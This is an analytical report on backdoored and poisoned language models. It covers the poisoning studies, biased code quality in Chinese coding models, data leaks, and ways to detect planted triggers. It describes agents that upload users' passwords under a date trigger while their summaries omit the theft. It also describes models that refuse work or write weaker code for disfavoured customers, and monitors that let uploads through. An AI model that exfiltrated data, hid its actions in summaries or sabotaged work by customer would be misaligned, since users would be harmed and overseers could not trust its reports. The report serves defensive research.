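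A trigger does nothing until the victim's model reads it, so the planter must either deliver it or choose something the victim's work already contains. A planter could deliver a trigger by leaving an odd string on a web page that the model will read, and no sample of the victim's usual work would contain that string. A trigger already present in the work could be the organisation's name in its file paths. A general-purpose evaluator would miss this second kind, but the victim could find it by testing the model on the victim's own files, under its own name, with each request repeated many times. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the naturally occurring trigger was far more effective than the delivered one, so organisations that fear being singled out have good reason to run such tests.

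Clean tests can also catch a backdoor that sometimes activates without its trigger. Some of Pallakonda and colleagues' models misfired on 0.3% of requests without the trigger, which would mean about 30 misfires in 10,000 clean tests. The tester would have to check the agent's actions, because its replies didn't mention the misfires. One model never misfired in 1,000 tests, so by the arithmetic above, its true rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.3%.

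Testers who can read the weights have other options, such as monitoring the model's internal activity. Anthropic found that this could flag when models from *Sleeper Agents* were about to misbehave.

### What an outsider can plant

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a share of the training data, and they typically assumed 0.1%. That made large models look fairly safe, because an outsider would have trouble getting that much text past a developer's filters. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

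Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, showed that the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained a trigger followed by random gibberish, to train the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

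Larger models train on more clean text, which ought to dilute the poison, but they also learn more from each example. Souly and colleagues suggest that the two effects roughly cancel out. They also found that multiplying the clean data by a hundred made little difference in fine-tuning.

An attacker could plausibly get 250 documents into a training set. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. The jailbreak text that reached DeepSeek R1 from public code repositories came from one person.

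People often quote the figure of 250 without mentioning the experiment's limits. Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour anyone could plant, and the team chose it partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a base model into a product. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models.

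More harmful behaviours seem to need different numbers of poisoned examples. Sanderson and colleagues got a model to comply with harmful requests using about 90 poisoned fine-tuning examples, though later preference training on clean data disabled the backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues never succeeded with fewer than 750, even when those made up nearly half the data, and succeeded often only from about 1,000. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of their data, which comes to 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as Souly's 250 documents. When they cut this to 500,000 tokens, close to Souly's amount, their largest model still obeyed the trigger on some requests. A larger clean dataset probably gives little protection, but the evidence doesn't show that 250 documents will plant any behaviour in any model.

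An ordinary outsider also has no way to make a developer collect the poisoned text. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied a way around this through benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models. Developers want high scores, so they look for training data that raises them. An attacker can publish data that raises scores but also contains a backdoor. Or the attacker can poison the test questions and wait for developers to train on them, either to cheat or by accident.

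Wu and colleagues tested five versions of the attack on two small models and three kinds of task. Scores rose in all 30 combinations, and the backdoor fired on 82% to 100% of triggered inputs. It still worked when the developer had another model rewrite the poisoned questions and then removed anything too close to the originals.

In two of the three tasks, Wu and colleagues compared the poisoned model with the same model before any extra training, so clean data might have raised the scores just as much. The attack needed between 2% and 10% of the examples to be poisoned, which is plausible for a small specialised dataset but not for one drawn from the whole web. Still, the study shows that a developer can be the victim of a backdoor while having good evidence that the poisoned data helped.

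An attacker can also plant a trigger without getting into anyone else's training data, by publishing a whole model and using its leaderboard ranking to attract users. Leaderboards rank models by benchmark scores or by users' votes. Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) showed in *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* that text, speech and image models could carry hidden behaviours and still rank highly. Many leaderboards publish their test questions, so an attacker can train on them. If users vote between anonymous answers, the attacker can give the model a recognisable style and vote for it.

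The easiest way to get a good score is to start from a good model. Suri and colleagues counted downloads from Hugging Face in May 2025 and found that about 38% of text-generating model downloads were altered versions of other people's models. One individual's compressed copy of a small Microsoft model had 304,000 downloads that month, compared with 316,000 for Microsoft's original. Nothing suggests that this copy was malicious, but many users already trust weights from someone other than the original developer, and anyone who publishes an altered copy has as much control over its weights as a developer would.

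### What a trigger reveals about its author

A discovered trigger is good evidence that somebody planted it, although, as discussed in the last section, training can produce odd associations by itself. It is much weaker evidence of who planted it. Zingg and colleagues point out that a developer could blame poisoned data, and Souly's result seems to strengthen this point, because an honest developer could overlook 250 documents among many millions.

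Investigators can test the copies of a model's weights that developers save during training to find out when a backdoor appeared, but the timing can mislead them about who planted it. It can be evidence because an outsider is more likely to have poisoned public pre-training text than private fine-tuning data. However, Hu and colleagues' backdoor barely showed after pre-training, because the base model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. It emerged during fine-tuning on clean data, so an investigator who relied on the timing alone would have accused the wrong people.

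Comparing models is more promising. Developers collect much of the same public text, so poisoned text on the web may well affect more than one of them. If unrelated models respond to the same trigger, an outsider most likely planted it. If a model shares a trigger with the base model it was built from, whoever made or poisoned the base becomes the more likely suspect. A trigger found in every version of one developer's models, and in no other developer's, is evidence against that developer, though an insider or a poisoned private dataset could produce the same pattern.

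The victim and the beneficiary may also be clues to who planted a trigger, but a planter can choose both so as to frame someone else. Matsuoka points out that a stranger can discover a trigger and exploit it, so the person who uses it may not be the one who planted it.

Matsuoka treats a model's country of origin as no evidence of a backdoor, since a fine-tuner, distributor or poisoner could have planted one in a model from any country. This is sound advice for interpreting a test result, but it is less convincing for deciding how hard to look for a backdoor, because some developers are easier to coerce than others. Hubinger's list of ways a backdoor can get into a model includes a government forcing a company to add one through fine-tuning.

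Only a developer controls the whole process. Zingg and colleagues note that the effect of poison is hard to predict, even for the person who writes it. Pallakonda and colleagues found that much depends on luck. In one set of four training runs with the same amounts of clean and poisoned data, the backdoor fired on between 23% and 99.7% of triggered requests, although the usual measure of training progress was almost identical. A developer can test several such copies and release the one whose backdoor works most reliably, while an outsider has to accept whichever copy the developer releases.

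Later training made backdoors fail in some experiments, but a hostile developer can also prevent this. It can poison every stage of training, which revived the backdoor for Sanderson and colleagues, or plant the backdoor last so that no clean training follows. It can design the backdoor to survive customers' fine-tuning. It can also shape a model's behaviour by choosing and ordering the training examples, which Zingg and colleagues list as a separate form of poisoning. An insider can do only the parts of this that colleagues don't notice. The developer also decides which safety tests to run before release and which results to publish.

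An attacker with full control may still produce a poor model. Zhan and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming problems before they planted the backdoor and 6.7% afterwards, a drop that any customer would notice. The fine-tuning itself may have caused most of the drop, since more training on clean examples of the same kind left the score just as low. Pallakonda and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter models scored about the same as the original on average across 18 benchmarks, so a customer choosing by those scores would have had no reason to reject them.

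## Do Chinese coding models write weaker code for Beijing's rivals, and is it deliberate?

The honest-developer test is meant to detect flaws that appear for one customer and not for another. Since late 2025, CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Hirundo have each reported finding such flaws in Chinese coding models. Each company gave models the same programming jobs many times, changed only the description of the customer, and got weaker code for some customers that Beijing dislikes. Their results make it fairly likely that some Chinese models do this to some extent. The size of the effect is much less certain than the headlines suggest, and none of the three companies has evidence that anyone intended it.

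The question matters because much software now depends on these models. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the past year, more than any other country's. The American coding tool Cursor has its own model, which is built on Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the control system in Tibet

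The earliest of the three studies was CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran the open weights of DeepSeek-R1 itself so that no filter in DeepSeek's app or hosted service could affect the results. It wrote 50 coding tasks covering ten areas of security. Before each task, it gave the model a standing instruction describing it as a helpful assistant that generates code, and it varied how that sentence ended. Most of the 121 variants named a kind of customer, a place or group, or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". CrowdStrike collected five answers for each combination of task and variant, which required 30,250 prompts per model.

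A second AI model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human graded 85 of the answers on the same scale, and the AI judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy when compared with those grades.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt named no customer and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is an increase of about 8 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%".

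Each variant produced 250 answers. If these were independent draws, chance alone could move the difference between two variants by about 7 points in either direction, so the Tibet result only just clears the margin. (They are not quite independent. Five answers to one task tend to be alike, which widens the margin, but using the same tasks for every customer narrows it.)

CrowdStrike also had 120 variants to compare with the baseline. A result usually counts as significant if chance would produce one like it less than 5% of the time. Even if R1 ignored the customer completely, about six of the 120 would therefore look significant on average, and an 8-point gap in one of them would not be very surprising.

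The pattern of which prompts led to less secure code is better evidence. CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. Chance alone is unlikely to produce that pattern. However, Tibet is the only trigger for which CrowdStrike gives a rate of insecure code. CrowdStrike also tested Western models but does not report whether the same names changed the security of their code, and the honest-developer test requires that comparison.

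In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete website, using a prompt that combined several triggers relating to the Uyghurs. R1 produced a working site with a sign-up form and an administration page, but the site didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the administration page. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. A similar request for a football fan club's website produced milder flaws.

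One attempt to reproduce the main result failed. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a researcher posting as gersonkroiz tested two of the triggers on 20 tasks, with five answers to each, and saw no noticeable difference from a neutral prompt. A public set of 282 security tasks, graded by an automatic code scanner instead of an AI judge, also showed no difference. R1 still solved ordinary programming problems normally when the prompts were much more hostile to the Chinese Communist Party.

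This is only weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. With 100 answers per trigger, the margin of error is about 12 points, so the first test could easily have missed an 8-point effect. The judge also rated about 85% of the ordinary answers vulnerable, which left little room for a trigger to raise that rate. The team also warned that it had no security background and that CrowdStrike had left out details that might matter.

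### Five models and a federal agency

In May 2026 Booz Allen, a large contractor to the American government, tried the same approach on newer models. Its report *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compares four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The models wrote programs such as an administration console and a login system, added features to existing code, and searched a program for ten flaws that Booz Allen had planted. Booz Allen used 27 variants of the customer and repeated key tests up to 15 times.

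The table shows how much each model's vulnerability score changed when the prompt said the code was for a US government agency. The 20% change was MiniMax's, according to ThreatCluster's *Kucoin Chinese AI Models Create Security Risks for US Code Development*, so by elimination the 5% change was DeepSeek's.

| Model | Developer | Change for a US agency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Alibaba (China) | +130% |
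| MiniMax M2.5 | MiniMax (China) | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek (China) | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot (China) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic (US) | −18% |

Booz Allen reports that three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code for the US government. One of those three showed a 5% rise, and Booz Allen gives no margin of error for any of the changes.

The margins of error are probably wide, because few programs were scored. Booz Allen's technical appendix lists 3,389 test runs, but because of refusals only 1,016 received a vulnerability score. Spread evenly over five models and 27 customers, that is seven or eight scored programs for each combination, from several different tasks. The federal agency may well have had more than its share, since it was a key test. Even so, a 5% rise is too small to be evidence of a real difference, and Claude's 18% fall may also be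 partly luck.

Refusals also make the scores harder to compare. If a model refuses some jobs for one customer but not for another, the programs left to score come from different sets of jobs.

A 130% increase is harder to dismiss, but it is a rise in an aggregate score, not in the share of flawed programs, so it can't be compared with CrowdStrike's 43%. A model with a low starting score can also more than double it with a few extra flaws.

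The study's best control is a set of paired requests. In one pair, a US organisation asks for a tool to detect either Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, or Cozy Bear, a Russian one. If a model refuses only the Chinese version, it isn't refusing simply because the request comes from a US organisation. Booz Allen writes that the Chinese models refused the Chinese version and accepted the Russian one in all cases, although its own chart shows no model refusing more than 80% of the China-related tasks. The difference in refusals is good evidence of political censorship in coding work. But Booz Allen reports the paired results only for refusals, so they don't show whether the security of the code follows the same pattern.

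Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally, but it still recommends a government ban on Chinese models. It also promotes its own ability to test foreign models, so it stands to gain from concern about them.

### One app, built 190 times for each customer

Hirundo, which evaluates and modifies AI models for other companies, ran a narrower and in some ways more careful experiment in October 2026. According to Luria, Hirundo downloaded a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder and had it build one kind of web service, in which users sign up, log in and store a secret. The model built the service 190 times each for a US defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group. It built another 380 apps as neutral controls, half for a football fan club and half for no particular client.

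Hirundo then ran each app and attacked it with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public test from ETH Zurich and LogicStar. An app counted as hackable if at least one attack worked. This is a better measure than an AI judge's opinion, which might shift if the customer's name appears in the code.

Attacking the apps also detects weaknesses better than an ordinary code scanner does. Hirundo tried a scanner on 1,840 of the apps, and it flagged two, whereas the attacks had succeeded against 1,144, according to a Russian news report on the study (Antipov, 2026, *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?*).

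Attacks broke into 70% of the apps for the US contractor and 59% of those for the Chinese contractor. With 190 apps in each group, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 190 + 0.59 × 0.41 / 190) ≈ 0.049

A 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction, so the measured gap is 11 points, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 21. Luria's headline figure of 19% is the same 11-point gap in relative terms.

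Hirundo reports two other gaps. About 47% of the apps for the Hong Kong group let any logged-in user read everybody else's secrets, compared with 37% of the neutral ones. The flawed apps usually checked that a user had logged in but not that the secret belonged to that user. When the prompt also asked for secure code, attacks broke into 74% of the US contractor's apps and 59% of the neutral ones. These gaps have margins of error of about 9 and 13 points, so both are also just large enough to be significant.

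Three results that barely meet the 5% standard for statistical significance are weaker evidence if many comparisons were possible. Four kinds of customer make six pairs, and Hirundo looked for two problems in each app, which gives 12 possible comparisons even without the extra security instruction. If all 12 were independent and there were no real differences, there would be a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Three would be much less likely, so luck is a poor explanation for all three results. But a common correction divides the 5% standard by the number of comparisons. Counting only the three that Hirundo highlights, each would need a probability below 1.7%, and on the rounded figures each is slightly above 2%.

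The choice of task is a bigger concern. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (anoni.net community, 2026) notes that Hirundo admits in its appendix that it picked this task because it had shown the clearest gap in a small sample of 11 tasks. The largest of 11 noisy gaps will usually look interesting even if no real gap exists. A large new run on the chosen task corrects for this if it excludes the apps from the first sample, but the result still applies only to one task chosen for being extreme. The average gap across all 11 tasks is probably smaller.

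As of 1 November, the anoni.net community had found no independent replication and no reply from Alibaba's Qwen team.

### How much does wording matter by itself?

Hirundo's 190 repetitions average out the randomness in the model's answers, but not the effect of the prompt's wording. If the phrase "for a US defense contractor" led to worse code for reasons unrelated to America, more repetitions would only make the misleading gap look more certain.

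Small, accidental differences in wording can make a model write less secure code. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) randomly replaced one character, three characters, or a whole word or word fragment in programming requests. They removed almost all randomness from the answers so that any change in the code would come from the change in the request. In one case, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" made a DeepSeek coding model drop the check that stops a malicious archive from writing files outside its own folder. The random changes made the code worse more often than they improved it.

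The least affected of their three models was the same Qwen3-Coder that Hirundo tested, which somewhat supports Hirundo's finding. But a customer's name is a larger change than a typing mistake, and it carries meaning that the model may use.

A test can separate the effect of the customer from the effect of the wording by describing each customer in many ways, such as "a supplier to the Pentagon" or "an American maker of missile parts", and checking whether the results for one customer are closer to each other than to the results for neutral descriptions. CrowdStrike came closer to this by combining places and groups with many kinds of organisation over 50 tasks, while Hirundo used one phrase per political customer. Hirundo also used two neutral prompts, one for a football club and one with no specified customer, and any gap between their results gives a rough measure of how much an innocent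 change of wording can affect the code.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Vechev, 2026) reports that agents wrote vulnerable code more often when the project's existing code was insecure. In tasks from real C and C++ projects, the average gap between secure and insecure existing code was 35.4%, far larger than any gap Hirundo found between customers. The agents often recognised the flaw they were copying. A customer with insecure software could therefore get less secure code from any developer's model, much like the ministry with the old programming language in the first section.

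*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), by Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, is the closest thing to a control with American models. They described the programmer in 18 ways, varying nationality, gender and experience, and collected more than 35,000 programs from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. The descriptions affected the models, which referred to the programmer's background in up to 65% of their answers. When the prompt described a person, Gemini's programs were correct slightly less often and GPT-OSS's slightly more often. Security flaws did not vary systematically with the description.

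If that null result held generally, it would count against the idea that any irrelevant detail about the user changes how secure the code is. But the tasks were algorithmic puzzles, which give a model few chances to omit a login check, and the researchers looked for flaws with automatic scanners, the kind of tool that missed nearly all the flaws in Hirundo's apps. The personas were also individual programmers, not armies or banned movements. None of these studies gave Hirundo's exact request to a range of American models, although that would be easy to do.

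### A backdoor or a by-product?

If the gaps are real, their cause is still disputed. Luria calls the earlier findings "early evidence of backdoors", but Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, points out that CrowdStrike itself had suggested a different explanation.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so DeepSeek probably added training to make its models comply. That training may have taught R1 to associate names such as Falun Gong with bad things in general, and the association may lead it to write worse code when those names appear. This would be a case of emergent misalignment, described in the first section, in which narrow training has surprisingly wide effects.

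The effect looks more like a by-product than a backdoor. The date trigger that Pallakonda and colleagues planted worked almost every time and hardly ever misfired, whereas Hirundo found that 70% of the apps written for a US contractor were hackable, against 59% of those written for a Chinese contractor. A careful saboteur might prefer a faint effect that hides among ordinary mistakes, as in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, but this one would hardly have been worth the risk. It would add only 11 hackable apps per 100 to the 59 that any attacker could already hack.

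The refusals also suggest that the weaker code is not deliberate sabotage. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. In some of those cases, R1's written reasoning contained a complete plan for the program, but its answer was a one-line apology. Someone who wanted to sabotage Falun Gong's software would want the group to use R1's code, and an abrupt refusal sends the group to another model.

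Booz Allen describes a case in which MiniMax M2.5, when asked for air-defence software, quoted an internal rule against helping with military systems and then wrote the program anyway. The code was worse than usual and included six "phantom imports", references to software libraries that don't exist. A program with that fault tends to fail immediately, so it wouldn't be useful for spying. The rule MiniMax quoted covered military work in general and did not mention the United States. This is only one example, but it suggests that weak code could result when a model has conflicting instructions to refuse and to help.

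CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model, made by training Meta's Llama on answers written by R1, and found that it often showed even stronger biases than R1. Training on thousands of answers could easily pass on a general attitude, but would pass on a secret trigger only if those answers included the trigger. This favours the by-product explanation only slightly, because DeepSeek also trained the smaller model and could have planted the trigger in both.

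If censorship training weakens code, every heavily censored model should show the effect, yet Kimi refused politically sensitive jobs much as the other Chinese models did and wrote equally secure code for the US agency. American defence contractors are not a forbidden subject in China either, so it is less obvious why censorship training should affect code written for them. A model might still pick up hostility to the American military from Chinese news and commentary, without any extra training. gersonkroiz's finding that R1 solved ordinary problems normally under hostile prompts counts against a general decline in effort.

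These objections don't rule out an unlucky phrase or some other unidentified association. They do little to support a backdoor, because Kimi's result would be just as puzzling if the Chinese state had ordered one.

If the by-product explanation is right, these gaps are an example of the obedient developer's risk from the first section, because an honest company that had to censor its model under the same law could ship the same fault without knowing it. The customer is still worse off, and an enemy can still exploit the fault. Anyone who reads Hirundo's post now knows which missing check to try exploiting first in software that Qwen3-Coder wrote, whether or not anyone at Alibaba intended the omission.

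### What happened when Hirundo removed the politics

Hirundo also tried to remove the gaps. It altered Qwen3-Coder's weights with what it calls behavioural unlearning, further training meant to make a model lose one habit and keep its other abilities. According to Antipov, Hirundo says this training used no programming tasks and none of the customer descriptions from the experiment. On Hirundo's own set of 500 political questions, the share of answers it judged censored or biased towards Beijing fell from 46.6% to 4%. Hirundo then had the altered model build the same apps.

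The last column below is worked out from the published percentages and group sizes, with a 95% margin.

| Comparison | Original model | Altered model | How far the gap shrank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackable: US contractor v. Chinese contractor | 70% v. 59% | 56% v. 55% | 10 points, ± 14 |
| Leaks secrets: Hong Kong group v. neutral | 47% v. 37% | 26% v. 30% | 14 points, ± 12 |
| Hackable despite a request for secure code: US contractor v. neutral | 74% v. 59% | 49% v. 48% | 14 points, ± 19 |

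Only the Hong Kong gap shrank in the altered model by more than the margin of error for the change. Luria says that all three gaps disappeared, and none of them is significant in that model, but a gap that was barely significant before and isn't now may not have changed at all.

The altered model also wrote better code for customers with no connection to politics. The leak rate in neutral apps fell from 37% to 30%, about the largest drop that chance would explain. When asked for secure code, the altered model produced hackable neutral apps 48% of the time, compared with 59% for the original. If Hirundo had removed only a bias against Beijing's rivals, these figures should not have changed. The extra training may have made the model's code more secure in general, though nobody has looked into why.

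The anoni.net community reports that the altered model still wrote significantly weaker code for the US contractor than for the neutral customers. It says Hirundo takes this to mean that the effect had moved from the country to the type of organisation. A simpler explanation would be that the model writes weaker code for defence contractors of any nationality, in which case part of the original gap between the US contractor and the neutral customers was unrelated to China.

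Luria is right that the experiment proves the weakness is in the weights. Hirundo ran a downloaded model on its own machines with identical requests, so no hidden filter or remote instruction could have caused the difference. CrowdStrike had ruled those out for R1 in the same way a year earlier. But this does not show whether the weakness is deliberate, because a planted backdoor, a side effect of censorship and an accidental reaction to a phrase would all be in the weights.

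If the details are right, training that never mentioned code or customers seems to have closed at least the Hong Kong gap, which suggests that the gap was connected to the model's political attitudes. CrowdStrike's explanation predicts this, so it fits Hirundo's result better than Hirundo's own talk of backdoors. The result doesn't rule out a backdoor, because the experiments in the last section found that many kinds of further training can weaken one.

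A proper control would give a second copy of Qwen3-Coder the same amount of unlearning on a harmless subject, such as praising football clubs. If the gaps closed in that copy too, their closing had nothing to do with politics. Hirundo sells the unlearning treatment that it reports as successful, so the control would be more convincing if someone else ran it. Hirundo has published the altered weights, so others can at least repeat the attacks.

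### Evidence that would separate intent from accident

More repetitions of Hirundo's experiment would show whether the gap is real, but finding out why it exists would require running the experiment with customers for whom the explanations predict different results.

Testing customers who offend China's censors against customers who would interest its intelligence services could help show whether weaker code is deliberate. A Falun Gong cookery site is politically toxic but of little value to a spy, while a Japanese shipyard's payroll system is valuable to a spy but politically harmless. If the model writes worse code for the cookery site and not for the shipyard, it is following the censors' sensitivities. If it does the reverse, somebody may have chosen the victims for their usefulness. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen both included the Islamic State among the hypothetical customers in their tests.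 Nearly every developer trains its models to avoid helping terrorists, so if both American and Chinese models wrote weaker code for that customer, it would show that disapproval alone can lower the quality of code.

The kind of flaw also helps show whether the weakness is deliberate. An accidental by-product should make the code worse in general, with more crashes and broken features as well as more security holes, whereas a saboteur would want programs that work perfectly except for one exploitable hole, preferably the same one each time. Hirundo's apps for the Hong Kong group tended to lack one particular check, but more than a third of the neutral apps lacked it too, and omitting it is a very common mistake. An unusual flaw that rarely appears in other customers' code would be far more suspicious.

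Researchers could also test whether censorship training alone produces the effect. They would take a model with no political training, train it to censor the same subjects using examples that contain no code, and then run the customer tests. If the model wrote weaker code for the Hong Kong group, the effect in Qwen3-Coder could be explained without deliberate sabotage. An accidental cause would become much less plausible if the effect never appeared across several models and several versions of the training.

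Alibaba, the developer, holds the most direct evidence. It could test any copies of Qwen3-Coder it saved during training to see when the gap appears. If the gap appears with the political training, that would support CrowdStrike's account. If it appears with the coding examples, the next step would be to search them for pairs that differ only in the customer's name and in whether the code is safe. Such pairs would have been planted deliberately, though possibly by an outsider.

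## Can a model send its user's data to outsiders without saying so?

Researchers have built models that send their user's files or passwords straight to an outsider without mentioning it, so this is possible at least in the laboratory. An attacker who gets data this way doesn't have to find a flaw, such as a missing login check, and break in. How the data gets out, and whether the user could notice, depends mainly on whose computer the model runs on.

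### Hosted services receive the data by design

The company that runs a hosted chatbot must receive users' questions to answer them, so it doesn't need a backdoor to collect them. Christakis, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, explains that when Europeans use DeepSeek's app, their data goes to servers in China without passing through a European branch. The privacy policy in force when the app launched in Europe did not mention where DeepSeek stored the data. The policy has named China since February 2025.

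Users can't see where their data goes after they submit it. In April 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had passed Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States, according to *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025), by the broadcaster Radio Free Asia. DeepSeek hadn't asked users for consent or disclosed the transfers in its privacy policy. One recipient, an affiliate of TikTok's owner ByteDance, also received users' prompts. DeepSeek said it used that company's cloud services to improve security and the user experience, but the regulator considered sending the prompts unnecessary, and DeepSeek stopped sending them. The regulator estimated that the transfers affected about 1.5 million users. That figure equals 50,000 daily users multiplied by 30 days, so it may count regular users many times.

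An honest company would have received the same data and might well have used an outside cloud provider too. According to *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*, the regulator's head of investigations, Nam Seok, said that services such as ChatGPT also send data abroad, and that DeepSeek's failure was not telling users or getting their permission. Carelessness can also expose the data. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the public, containing more than a million lines, including chat histories and secret keys.

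A company may also have to hand over data against its wishes. The Czech cyber security agency, NÚKIB, raises this concern in its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025). The warning cites a 2017 law that requires every Chinese organisation to support national intelligence work and keep it confidential. Testing the model would not reveal such a handover, because the copying would happen on the company's servers and need not involve the model.

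The Czech warning covers DeepSeek's app, its website and the API that other companies use to build its models into their products. It exempts DeepSeek's open models if they run locally and cannot communicate with the company's servers. This exemption is sensible for data leaks, since a model running that way cannot send data to DeepSeek.

### What a downloaded model needs in order to leak

Running a model's weights produces text, which does not open a network connection. Program code packaged with the weights could open one, but that would be ordinary malware. A model that only chats, on a computer with no network connection, can read any secrets its user types but cannot send them anywhere.

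The risk appears when someone puts the model inside an agent, a program that offers it tools, such as one that runs commands. When the model writes a request in the right format, known as a tool call, the program carries it out and returns the result. Data can leave only if the model writes a call that sends it, the program runs that call, the tool can reach the data, and the network lets it through. Preventing any one of these stops the leak.

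Many programmers use a hosted model through an agent on their own machine. Gold (2026) points out in *Why I Won't Run Untrusted Models in My Coding Agent* that such an agent sends prompts and files to the provider and then runs the commands that come back. The provider can therefore do roughly what it could do if the user had installed its software. It can also choose victims by the organisation or country a request comes from, without needing a hidden trigger.

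Gold won't use any open-weight model in a coding agent, even one that runs locally, because the weights could contain a hostile trigger. This rule is stricter than the Czech exemption, and safer for an agent with free use of a networked computer. The Czech condition only rules out contact with servers run by DeepSeek or its affiliates, but a backdoor could send data to any address chosen by whoever planted it.

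### An agent that uploads passwords and keeps quiet

Pallakonda and colleagues built the local version of this attack. Their date-triggered agents, described in the third section, were based on Alibaba's small Qwen3 models. When the date was in 2026, the agents almost always uploaded the user's passwords and access keys from the machine to an outside address, while also doing the work the user had asked for.

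At the standard setting, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, none of the backdoored agents' replies mentioned the upload. When the researchers showed the original Qwen3 models the same upload in a conversation, more than 90% of replies mentioned it. The backdoored agents learned to stay silent from training conversations in which the replies ignored the upload. The researchers had not added any reward for hiding it.

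The silence matters because users may approve every command at first, but after weeks of good results many switch to automatic approval and read only the agent's summary. In this experiment, the summary would have been accurate except that it left out the theft. When the agent uploaded the data, it also ran the legitimate command 95% to 97% of the time.

Eighteen standard benchmarks, covering knowledge, reasoning, coding, tool use and safety, did not reveal the backdoor either. The larger agents matched the original model's average, while the 4-billion-parameter ones scored about six points below it. A clean version fine-tuned on the same conversations, without the poisoned copies, lost about seven points, so the fine-tuning had caused the drop.

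In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) built another backdoored agent, which leaked stored user information through its ordinary tools. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (October 2026) showed that fine-tuned weights alone could make an agent send a secret out of an isolated environment, and that the leak appeared in network logs.

### Four ways to look for the backdoor

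Pallakonda and colleagues tried four detection methods on their own agents. The methods differ most in what they require of the person using them.

| Method | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check each tool call before it runs | The tool calls, which anyone running the agent can see | Caught every upload, with false alarms on 1.73% of legitimate calls |
| Sample many answers at high randomness | The weights, and a way to recognise a hostile call | At the highest setting, backdoored models attempted the upload in 2% to 4% of requests without the trigger, and clean twins never did |
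| Compare the weights with the base model's | The base model, and a clean twin trained in the same way | The backdoored weights had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as the twin's |
| Run alignment benchmarks | The benchmarks and a clean twin | No reliable difference |

The tool-call monitor has two stages. A small classifier rates every call as safe, doubtful or critical in about four milliseconds. Calls rated critical go to a larger model, which is also given the conversation and checks whether the user's request justifies them. On its own, the classifier caught every upload but also stopped 16.35% of legitimate calls. An agent that makes 500 legitimate calls a day would trigger about 82 false alarms, which the second stage would reduce to about nine.

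The monitor detected all 3,181 uploads in the test, but every upload used the same command, placed in a different conversation. The perfect detection rate therefore shows that the monitor recognises one attack consistently, but it is little evidence of how many kinds of attack the monitor would recognise. Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give no margin of error for the rate. The classifier did recognise the upload command without having seen it in training. When the researchers used a smaller second-stage model, however, that model overruled the classifier and let two uploads through.

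High-randomness sampling is useful because it doesn't require knowing the trigger, and it takes much less work than trying every possible date or phrase. A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks less probable next tokens. At ordinary settings, the backdoored agents almost never made the upload without the trigger. At very high settings, the upload depended less on the trigger and sometimes appeared in response to innocent requests. The clean twins never produced it in 12,000 trials.

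The difficulty is recognising the hostile call. The researchers searched for the exact command they had planted. A real defender would not know the command and would need something like the classifier to pick it out. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest this approach but have not tested it on other attacks.

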